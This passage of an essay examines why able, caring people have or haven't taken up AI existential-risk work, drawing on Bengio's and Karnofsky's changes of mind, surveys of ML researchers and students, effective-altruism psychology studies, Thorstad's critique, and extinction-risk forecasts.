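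When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 was then noticeably better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental beyond using more computing power and longer training or more data. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing, and if it worked, human-level AI could be close. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed a letter in favor of more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

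The order of events matters when planning a recruiting campaign. The arguments about AI safety had been available to Bengio for years, but he studied them closely only after he had watched a machine do something he hadn't expected and had become worried. That reading led him to conclude that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

He soon testified before the US Senate, and told TIME in 2023 that he intended to shift his own work towards technical safety research. He then chaired the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that can explain and predict without having goals of their own.

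Hinton changed his mind at almost the same time. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to warn about the risks, and Bengio told TIME that the two had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". A prominent part of Hinton's case is about hardware. Copies of a digital system can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits a second, so any machine that reached the human level would soon pass it. Because Hinton and Bengio separately abandoned a long-held opinion within months of each other, they were probably responding to the same thing, most likely the new language models.

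A supporter of recruiting can count Bengio as a success, since he was able and public-spirited all along and began working on the risk once he had good evidence, which nobody could have shown him in 2016. Salamon can reply that he had met the arguments at least seven years before he began, and that someone with more epistemic rationality would have asked then what to do if the forecast of decades or centuries was wrong. Bengio partly agrees, and calls himself short-sighted for having ignored the dangerous uses of his research. He contrasts the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10% possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

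A thinking-skills workshop might try to teach Szilard's habit, and perhaps that would have brought Bengio in sooner. But Bengio's case is evidence against the simplest form of each view. Lack of contact can't explain his absence, because several people had already raised the problem with him. He also turned out to be more useful than his need for a push would have suggested. A recruiter who had ruled him out in 2016 because he hadn't come by himself would have made a serious mistake.

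### What other experts have heard

LeCun saw the same language models and did not change his mind. Severin Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero. Field wanted to know whether sceptical experts had considered and rejected the arguments or had never properly encountered them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

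| Idea in AI safety | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if wiser) | 77% |

About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so the figures for ordinary experts are probably somewhat worse. Instrumental convergence is one of the basic arguments in AI safety, but 70% of the academics had either never heard of it or only heard of it. These respondents are some of the people best placed to work on AI safety.

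It is less clear that ignorance explains their lack of concern. Field found that the experts who knew least about instrumental convergence were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers may have produced some of the correlation, since their jobs involve both knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. Also, people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

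Field also tested this more directly by randomly assigning each expert one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a WIRED article that avoided existential risk. Opinions hardly shifted, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the warnings and the article. Only 87 people reached the follow-up questions, or about 22 per reading, so he could have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes. An excerpt from Russell was unlikely to change many people's course, since his whole book had not changed Bengio's.

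Conversation may work better. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and put the main arguments to them one at a time. Three-quarters had already heard of AI safety. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* gives the response rate as 82 out of 86 and suggests that the interviews may have had more effect on people who were new to the subject. However, Gates had no comparison group, and people may give generous answers to someone who has listened to them at length.

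Far fewer were ready to change their research. Gates asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, mostly leaving out those who had rejected the arguments, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Others said the problem wasn't theirs to address, and many of the researchers assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with the danger, much as Bengio had been content to leave safety to other people.

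The field may struggle to convince outsiders partly because it writes for people like its own members. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave the same eight texts and talks to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and asked them to rate how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. The researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* best and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI least, although effective altruists tend to think highly of Carlsmith's talk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they complained about philosophy, speculation and a lack of empirical evidence.

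This was a small pilot. Everyone received the material in the same suggested order with the authors' names attached, and a talk by Gates, who helped to run the test, came second. Participants may also have liked a text without being persuaded by it. One commenter noted that some of the favourites covered existential risk the least, so a field that used them might attract people to safer-sounding problems that matter less. Even so, the complaints fit Bengio's story. These researchers wanted evidence from real systems, and a few months later he changed his mind when he saw some.

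### Agreeing and acting

Students are easier to reach than professors and have less to unlearn. In 2022 researchers surveyed 938 students at New York University about effective altruism. 41% said they had heard of it, but only 7.4% could explain what it was. (The general public also overclaims. About 19% of American adults say they have heard of effective altruism, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* estimates the true share at 2.6% or less.) After reading a one-page introduction, a quarter of the students agreed fairly strongly with the main ideas, and roughly nine in ten of those had not known what effective altruism was.

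The researchers then picked out the 83 students (8.8% of the sample) who agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more, and scored well on scales for wanting to help effectively and caring about distant people. Only 12 of them had clearly known about effective altruism, and six said they belonged to the university's group. If the sample reflects the whole university, about 3,800 sympathetic students there hadn't heard of effective altruism.

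This is about as close as these surveys come to measuring p, because the researchers chose the 83 by their attitudes, not by whether they had joined. Six out of 83 is 7%, and recruiters had presumably brought in some of the six. But the researchers didn't measure competence or judgement, and nobody would claim that a tenth of a university's students are above Salamon's threshold. There is also slight evidence in her favour, since students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were somewhat more likely to know about effective altruism already (a correlation of 0.17), as one would expect if p rises with ability.

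The students' good intentions shrank fast when acting on them took any effort at all.

| What students said or did | Share of all 938 |
|---|---|
| Could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities | 62.8% |
| Could imagine changing career to do the most good | 42.9% |
| Said they would like an effective altruism newsletter | 27.0% |
| Clicked on the link to the website where they could sign up | 2.3% |
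| Signed up with a university address | 0.2% at most |

The 3,800 sympathetic students are a very loose upper limit on how many recruits the university could supply. A newsletter is free and easy to delete unread, whereas changing careers may take years and mean giving up a salary and a circle of colleagues. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years of professional experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had ever made, and these were people who had already decided to try.

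A recruiter doesn't need many of them, though. Another 17 people with NYU addresses signed up for 80,000 Hours' newsletter while the survey was running. If all 17 took the survey, they made up 1.8% of the sample, which would correspond to about 900 people at a university of 50,000. If one in fifty of those 900 eventually took up the work, a single university would supply 18 people, a useful number for such a small field. Nobody knows whether one in fifty is realistic, and at one in a thousand the university would supply about one person.

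The students also read a short text about existential risk, which mentioned Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe this century. Afterwards, 51% of them put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 10% or more, though the figure they had just read probably raised their answers. But 48% of the students who gave these high estimates did not agree that reducing the risk should be among the world's most important priorities, even though they had been reached and apparently convinced, at least about the probability.

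## The view that what is missing is concern for distant and future people

The commenter elharo accepted Salamon's inference that too few people have all three traits, but he thought the scarce one was caring, not epistemic rationality. He saw a "massive lack of caring", and countless people who cared only about their own group or their own interests.

elharo's first example is charity. Many donors support a park down the street instead of refugees in poor countries, and he thinks they do it because they care more about people who live nearby and look like them. His second is climate change denial. He thinks deniers are willing to harm poorer people and future generations to protect their own interests, and he doesn't think they are seriously misinformed. In his view, their bad reasoning follows from their lack of caring, so teaching them to think better would change nothing. He called CFAR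 a very low-effectiveness charity, although he had found its training useful for getting things done.

ChristianKl replied that caring doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. Someone who cares a great deal about humanity may still dismiss the danger from AI because a friendly superintelligence would be so wonderful. Bengio's account of why he looked away from the danger fits this reply well, since the thought that pained him would hardly hurt someone who didn't care.

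Salamon addresses this view in the post, where an imaginary sceptic asks why CFAR doesn't just spread altruism. She answers that good intentions have contributed to some of history's disasters, and that ideas about what to do are scarcer than people willing to make sacrifices. She offers no measurements. The AI safety field had rich backers and unspent grants in 2015, which supports her claim as far as money goes. But this doesn't show that people were as willing to give up their careers, since that is harder for a physicist than giving away ten million dollars is for a billionaire.

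Existential risk also differs from elharo's examples. When a donor funds the park, the refugees go without that money, but extinction would kill the donor, her children and everyone who uses the park. Indifference to strangers, which can explain why people neglect malaria, can't by itself explain why they neglect something that might kill them too.

### Near and far

elharo is right that donors favour their own. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated a set of older experiments on charity with 1,403 Americans and found a preference for helping one's own group of about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Whether this comes from a lack of concern or a lack of thought is harder to tell. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, reviewed the research and found both. The best charities are hundreds of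 times more effective than typical ones. Many donors see giving as a matter of personal preference, much as elharo would expect, while many others want to give effectively and have mistaken ideas about how.

Loyalty to one's own group doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Law and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary adults with effective altruists and with people who had given an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists and organ donors had broader moral concern than the ordinary adults. But in all three groups, people who valued group loyalty more were also more impartial and more effective in their altruism. If that holds up, recruiters have no reason to avoid people devoted to their town or regiment.

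### Two kinds of concern

Psychologists ran ten studies on what makes effective altruism appealing at first sight and found two separate traits. The first, expansive altruism, is a willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, including people who are far away and stir no particular emotion. Someone high in it agrees, for example, that she would make significant sacrifices for people she will never meet. The second, effectiveness-focus, is a preference for whatever helps most, even when that means turning somebody away. Someone high in it agrees, for example, that one should choose the option the evidence shows is most effective, even when another has more emotional pull.

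Expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus are only weakly correlated. The correlation among American adults was 0.23, so a person's score on one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Expansive altruism was correlated with ordinary empathic concern (0.48), but effectiveness-focus was not. In a set of hypothetical giving tasks, people high in expansive altruism gave more money away, but only those high in effectiveness-focus were more likely than others to choose a large number of anonymous victims over a single identified one.

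| Group | Number surveyed | Scored 5 or more out of 7 on both traits | Scored 6 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, recruited online | 534 | 14% | 3% |
| New York University students, through the business school | 96 | 6% | 2% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 81% | 33% |

Fourteen per cent of American adults would be about 37 million, so the rarity of the trait can hardly explain why the field has only about a thousand people. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort and, as the NYU students in the previous section showed, may lead to little action. One of the researchers thought that even 6% was probably too high an estimate of the share who would become deeply involved. The link between the traits and interest in effective altruism is probably also weaker than it looks. As a commenter pointed out, the researchers had dropped questions that didn't predict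 that interest, so the remaining ones were bound to predict it fairly well.

Vael Gates, who interviewed the AI researchers discussed earlier, gave the questions to 27 first-year students in a Stanford class called "Preventing Human Extinction". They scored about the same as the general public, and only one scored above 5 on both traits. Gates also took the test and scored 6.3 for effectiveness-focus but 4.2 for expansive altruism, slightly below the average American. So a person can spend years on existential risk without unusually high expansive altruism, at least as this questionnaire measures it.

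The split also makes the disagreement between elharo and Salamon less clear-cut. CFAR's original definition of do-gooding included looking for the projects that help most, which is close to effectiveness-focus and is partly a habit of thought. Among the 96 students, willingness to consider contrary evidence correlated with effectiveness-focus (0.24) but hardly at all with expansive altruism (0.05). The sample is small, but the result suggests that Salamon could fairly blame poor thinking for some of what elharo would see as a lack of concern.

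### Most of humanity, or all of it

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was greater, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, as most did, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Some groups read a version in which the victims were zebras, and others read one in which the catastrophe made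 people sterile instead of killing them. A third version included a short reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, survivors would have a future without war, crime or sadness.

The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
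|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra result is the most informative. People feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying person, so they had less suffering to think about, and more of them noticed the loss of the species. Sterility had a similar effect in Britain, but in America the difference could have been due to chance. Compassion for the victims seems to draw attention to the first 80% of deaths.

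A hospice nurse might sit with dying strangers and spend her holidays helping at a refugee camp. By most people's standards, she cares more than almost anyone. If she answers the question by thinking about the people who would die, as her work has taught her to do, she will probably say that the first difference is greater. A recruiter looking for caring people will find her easily, but may then be puzzled that the case for preventing extinction in particular doesn't move her.

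elharo might count the first row of the table as support, since most people don't give the long future much weight unless someone brings it up. But the reminder ran to only a few sentences, and it roughly doubled the share. That looks more like something people had overlooked than something they didn't care about. In both countries, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans read the reminder and kept to the other answer, and some of them may simply have disagreed with Parfit. (The next section covers considered reasons for putting other problems first.)

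The figures for people who already put existential risk first come from only 65 respondents. Many of them had probably seen Parfit's example before, so they may have picked up their views from the community they joined.

### Large numbers

Concern may also fail to grow with the number of people at stake, which psychologists call insensitivity to scale. They often describe it with a formula from research on brightness and loudness. If n people die, the loss feels about as large as

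k × n<sup>β</sup>,

where k is a constant and β is below 1. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite a study of war deaths that put β at 0.32. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would feel only about nine times as bad as the deaths of eight million. But β rose to 0.99, almost exact proportion, when people saw the same totals as deaths per day.

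In their first experiment, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small country and compared aid programmes. Two would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students preferred the small-camp programme, and 44% said it was better to save lives there, although nearly all of them knew the numbers saved were equal. In a second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. The plane would meet another 45% of the need in a small camp, or another 2% in a large one.

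Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in all. They replicated the second result twice, but in three repeats of the first experiment they found the opposite of the original result, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp. The second result may simply reflect the wording of the question, which asked how much the plane would benefit "this camp". A plane that meets nearly half of a camp's need does benefit that camp more than one that meets a fiftieth.

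Other experiments suggest that people respond to numbers when something helps them to. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) asked Americans to imagine giving towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People asked only about the 20 offered about $47 on average, while those who had first said what they would give to one child offered about $90. Nobody actually paid, and even the larger sum is far from treating every child equally, but the effect of one extra question suggests that insensitivity to scale is not a fixed limit on how much people can care.

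### Arguing, selecting and appealing to self-interest

If people lack concern for the future, the obvious remedy is moral argument, and Schubert's reminder shows that a few sentences can change a judgement. Changing people's priorities is harder. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans who considered the issue alone agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

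Lack of concern for distant people can't fully explain that ranking. The median American in these surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%. Spread evenly over that period, this comes to about 170,000 expected American deaths a year, roughly four times the number who die on the roads. Someone who cared only about Americans and not at all about the far future would still have reason to take such a risk very seriously.

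Coleman and colleagues then tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In the first, participants said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about all of humanity. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing than a control group to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as health care. The second, a 10- to 15-minute lesson on expected value, also didn't change priorities, and it lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

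The researchers suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The averages differed by more than a point, perhaps because everyone in the first experiment had just read the scenario of certain death. Answers this unstable are a poor guide to what people would do with their careers. A quarter of an hour is also very little teaching, and the section "Can clear thinking and concern be taught?" covers longer attempts.

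Recruiters could instead look for people who already have both traits. The psychologists who developed the two scales partly had this use in mind, but they warned against using them to choose among applicants, because applicants can tell which answers to give. A cutoff of 5 on both scales would also have excluded Gates. And effectiveness-focus correlates mildly (0.34) with willingness to harm a few people to benefit many. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists accepted such harm more readily than the organ donors did. Selecting strongly for the trait might bring more people who are comfortable with that trade into the field, and Salamon's remark about good intentions and disasters applies especially to them.

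The remaining option is to tell people that they and their families might die, instead of asking them to care about the far future. The writer Scott Alexander made a case for this in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, doesn't seem to be popular. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested various ideas on about 1,200 British adults. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risks best, and longtermism came last by a wide margin. These were pilot results that depended on short descriptions, and a reply under Alexander's post mentions earlier tests by the same organisation in which longtermism did about as well as existential risk.

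People can like an idea without wanting to work on it, though. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement with AI, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign that followed this advice could attract many recruits who wanted to work on those problems rather than existential risk. In 2022, a grant-maker who wanted recruiters to lead with existential risk admitted to knowing relatively few full-time workers whom that message alone had brought in, though this seemed less true a year later.

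Self-interest also gives a person much less reason to do the work than to hope that somebody does it. Suppose one researcher's whole career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. Her own chance of survival improves by the same amount, which is too little to justify a pay cut. Across eight billion people, it comes to an average of 80 lives saved. To find that worth a career, she has to care about a great many people she will never meet, though they could all be alive today.

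## The view that capable people stay away for good reasons

Salamon's argument depends on existential risk being as important as its advocates think. If it is, the absence of capable, caring people from the field suggests that few such people exist. But if the world has plenty of them and hardly any choose this work, perhaps the work is less important than its advocates think.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, shows how much one absent person should count:

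odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

The odds here are the odds that the work deserves its priority. The share of able, caring people who come to the work by themselves is p, as before, if it does deserve its priority, and q if it doesn't. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. Someone who gives the work a 50% chance of deserving its priority, and then meets an able, caring person working on something else, should lower that chance to 10%. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.01, she should lower it only to 49%.

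This is awkward for Salamon, who needs p to be close to 1. The closer it is, the more a single absent person weakens the case for the priority, unless Salamon can show that this person was below the threshold.

People who join count as evidence too. With the lower pair of figures, one able person who joins multiplies the odds by five, and about forty absences cancel that out. But this calculation treats each person's choice as independent evidence. If ten economists ignore AI because other economists ignore it, their absence is closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

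Capable people's absence from the field is also evidence of good reasons to stay away only if they have considered the argument for working on existential risk. A vet who has never heard the argument provides no such evidence by remaining a vet. If someone studied it for three years and then rejected it, her decision is some evidence, and others can examine her reasons.

### A critic who looked closely

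David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is such a person. During the pandemic he took a three-year post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He wrote papers about it, organised conferences and worked in a building full of effective altruists. He admires their work on poverty and global health, and gives money to it. So he has heard the case for longtermism, and he seems to care about distant people.

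When Pierson and Gibert interviewed Thorstad for *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, they asked what he liked least about effective altruism, and he named existential risk first. He doesn't think the risk is very high or that the work donors fund against it is especially effective, and he believes some of that work does harm. He saw the turn to longtermism as a move away from work backed by good evidence.

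Some of his objections are about arithmetic. One of his papers is titled "High risk, low reward", and a simple model shows how a high risk of extinction can go with a low reward for reducing it. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in six in every century, forever. Removing this century's risk completely gives a one in six chance of saving a future that would otherwise be lost. But the risk returns next century, so that future lasts only six centuries on average, counting this one. A one in six chance of saving six centuries is worth one century. If the risk is one in a thousand per century, the future is longer but the chance of saving it is smaller, and the value is again one century.

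The enormous numbers in longtermist arguments depend on the assumption that the risk will fall steeply after the present period and stay low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks it has little evidence behind it. If the risk dropped to one in a million per century from the next century on, removing this century's one-in-six risk would add about 170,000 centuries to humanity's expected future.

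Even one century matters a great deal, though, because it includes everyone now alive. Thorstad himself observes that effective altruists have recently begun to argue that people needn't be longtermists to worry about AI. His arithmetic barely weakens that argument. The remaining disputes are over how high the risk is and whether more people could lower it.

He is less critical of work on pandemics. He credits effective altruists with being among the few who gave warnings before COVID, and thinks the work is worth doing, though preventing malaria might do more good. He is much harsher about work on AI. He thinks lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, which left fraud and deepfake pornography without needed rules. He also thinks donors' money has pulled academic AI ethics away from its main subjects. Pierson isn't sure, because she sees plenty of AI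 ethics jobs and grants that have nothing to do with extinction.

### What good forecasters expect

Thorstad is not the only one who thinks the risk is low. From June to October 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

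They also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. In September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) described a set of forecasts by four leading AI models.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 |
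|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.7% | 2% | 9% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | 6% | 12% | 19% |

The experts of 2026 were a different group from the specialists of 2022, so the lower figures don't show that anybody changed their mind. The AI models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he found it awkward that his estimate was so far from those of both groups in the 2022 tournament, and asked whether he should lower it or whether something was wrong with the results. He also pointed out that Toby Ord's figure of about 16% for all causes was sixteen times the superforecasters'. That comparison is a little unfair to them, since Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes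 disasters that people survive.

But the superforecasters' figure is too high to justify ignoring the subject. A 1% chance that eight billion people die means 80 million expected deaths, or about a million for each year between the tournament and 2100, which is more than malaria kills annually. Someone who accepts the estimate needs a further reason to decline the work, such as Thorstad's doubt that it achieves much.

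Nobody can check these estimates in the usual way either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die. The institute's project with AI models partly avoids this problem by also forecasting much smaller disasters, whose outcomes people will be able to check, though a forecaster who does well on those may still be wrong about extinction.

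The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no validated method produced any of these probabilities, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on them. Their objection applies equally to the superforecasters' 1% and Alexander's 33%. It matters less for careers than for laws, because a government owes its citizens an explanation they could accept, while a chemist who changes jobs because of a guess mostly risks her own time.

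### Arguments one cannot refute

Many people understand the case for working on existential risk, find no mistake in it and carry on as before. Salamon might think they have too little epistemic rationality, but Alexander defends the habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex post. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously right, until the replies to them convinced him again.

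Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. They were nearly as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. Now, even if a new theory of the Bronze Age makes sense to him, he won't change his mind.

Bayes' rule supports him, because an argument's persuasiveness is evidence only if true arguments are more likely to persuade than false ones. If a listener would find nine in ten true arguments convincing and nine in ten false ones convincing too, finding an argument convincing should not change her opinion.

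The New York University students who accepted a high chance of extinction but wouldn't make preventing it a top priority may have been doing something like this, since they had just read a short text on a subject they knew little about. Alexander thinks acting on whatever argument seems sound is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, because they will eventually meet a swindler. His most extreme example is the terrorist with an engineering degree, who is clever enough that he has never lost an argument badly, and so hasn't learned to distrust arguments that seem convincing.

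This is uncomfortable for a field that recruits by argument, because such a field will attract people who act on arguments. Alexander says these people include some of the best thinkers he knows, but also Velikovsky's followers. He is still glad they exist, because nobody else would discover that a belief everyone shares is wrong.

Sending a better essay to someone with this habit will not help much. She might respond to something she can observe, as Yoshua Bengio did, or to the opinion of specialists she trusts. Alexander's solution was to trust specialists. This works for ancient history because archaeologists know the evidence and some have answered Velikovsky. Someone who applies the same rule to AI first has to find out whether the specialists have considered the question.

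### Karnofsky's missing experts

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later led the Open Philanthropy Project. He described his own use of the rule, and why he gave up part of it, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2007, people who would later call themselves effective altruists told him about the danger from AI. He enjoyed the subject and accepted the basic logic. Very powerful AI seemed possible, and he saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values.

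He didn't act on it, because he felt unqualified to judge and looked instead at who else was convinced. He considered the most important fact about MIRI's views to be that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that any really important topic probably has a community of experts, and that if they were silent, they most likely had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to reply. His friends' reactions fitted this, since they thought such arguments seemed crazy in a way that was hard to refute.

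MIRI's behaviour made him more doubtful. Its staff seemed to think they might build artificial general intelligence themselves, well ahead of everyone else, and he saw few signs that they could run even an ordinary organisation well. It was sensible to notice this, because a person who can't judge an argument can often judge whether the people making it have realistic plans.

By 2012 he thought he had found the experts' missing counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals in the world. He thought it could instead be a "tool", which works out an answer for people to act on, as a route planner does. Friends in technical jobs found this idea natural, and he used it in a long critique of MIRI that he published.

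Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in machine learning. Most of their colleagues either weren't interested in MIRI's questions or didn't want to look unserious by discussing them, and they didn't necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing the danger. In June 2014 he wrote that the lack of activity might come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or that people might be doing nothing even though action could well help, and he guessed it was the second.

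Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year and provided an unplanned test of how experts would respond to MIRI's argument. Karnofsky had skimmed the book beforehand and thought it made much the same case more carefully. He would have strongly predicted that machine-learning researchers would ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. He saw no AI researcher use his tool argument, and friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had not been keeping a strong counterargument to themselves.

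He had been waiting for a verdict on the question, but he concluded that no academic field was responsible for reaching one. The question mixed technical and social problems, it didn't bear on anything computer scientists needed to solve that year, and successful researchers were often too busy with their own work to think about it.

Karnofsky is now less inclined to take a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument is wrong. He will spend more time on strange ideas, and needs less proof before deciding that people have ignored an idea rather than refuted it. But he kept part of his rule. He still won't bet on a strange idea without investigating it thoroughly, and he thinks people with little time to investigate can quite reasonably support well-tested charities.

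He mostly admits that his evidence is limited. It came from a few interviews, friends of friends and his own opinion of a book's critics. He was also sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, though he thinks his social circle had only a minor effect. He calls his reasons "far from conclusive" and says he wouldn't necessarily think someone unreasonable for keeping his old view.

Still, asking people why they stay away is the right way to choose between the two readings, and few others had tried it. In 2013 and 2014, machine-learning researchers mostly stayed away because they hadn't thought about existential risk. A decade later, Field's survey found many who still didn't know the basic ideas. Their absence should therefore be treated as weak evidence that there are good reasons to stay away, and Thorstad's as stronger evidence, because he has thought about the subject and can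 give his reasons.

Karnofsky's history also counts against treating slowness to accept the argument as a sign of inability. He heard it in 2007 and took about eight years to be convinced. The organisation he led then became a major funder of the field.

### Wrong about progress, perhaps right about danger

Some predictions by forecasters and AI researchers have become testable since 2016. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

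Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but still underestimated its progress. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it had reached 94% by September.

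The record of AI researchers is the most direct evidence on Karnofsky's old rule, since they are the kind of experts whose endorsement he once waited for. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand of them were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the median forecast was much too late.

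It is tempting to conclude that the same people must be wrong about extinction, but that doesn't follow. An estimate of the danger has at least two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose a superforecaster reached 2% by multiplying 50% by 4%. If recent progress persuades her that very powerful AI is certain to arrive this century, her estimate doubles to 4%. To reach Alexander's 33%, she would also have to raise the second number about eightfold, and she can't learn from a mathematics benchmark whether to do that. Faster progress might raise it somewhat by leaving people less time to prepare.

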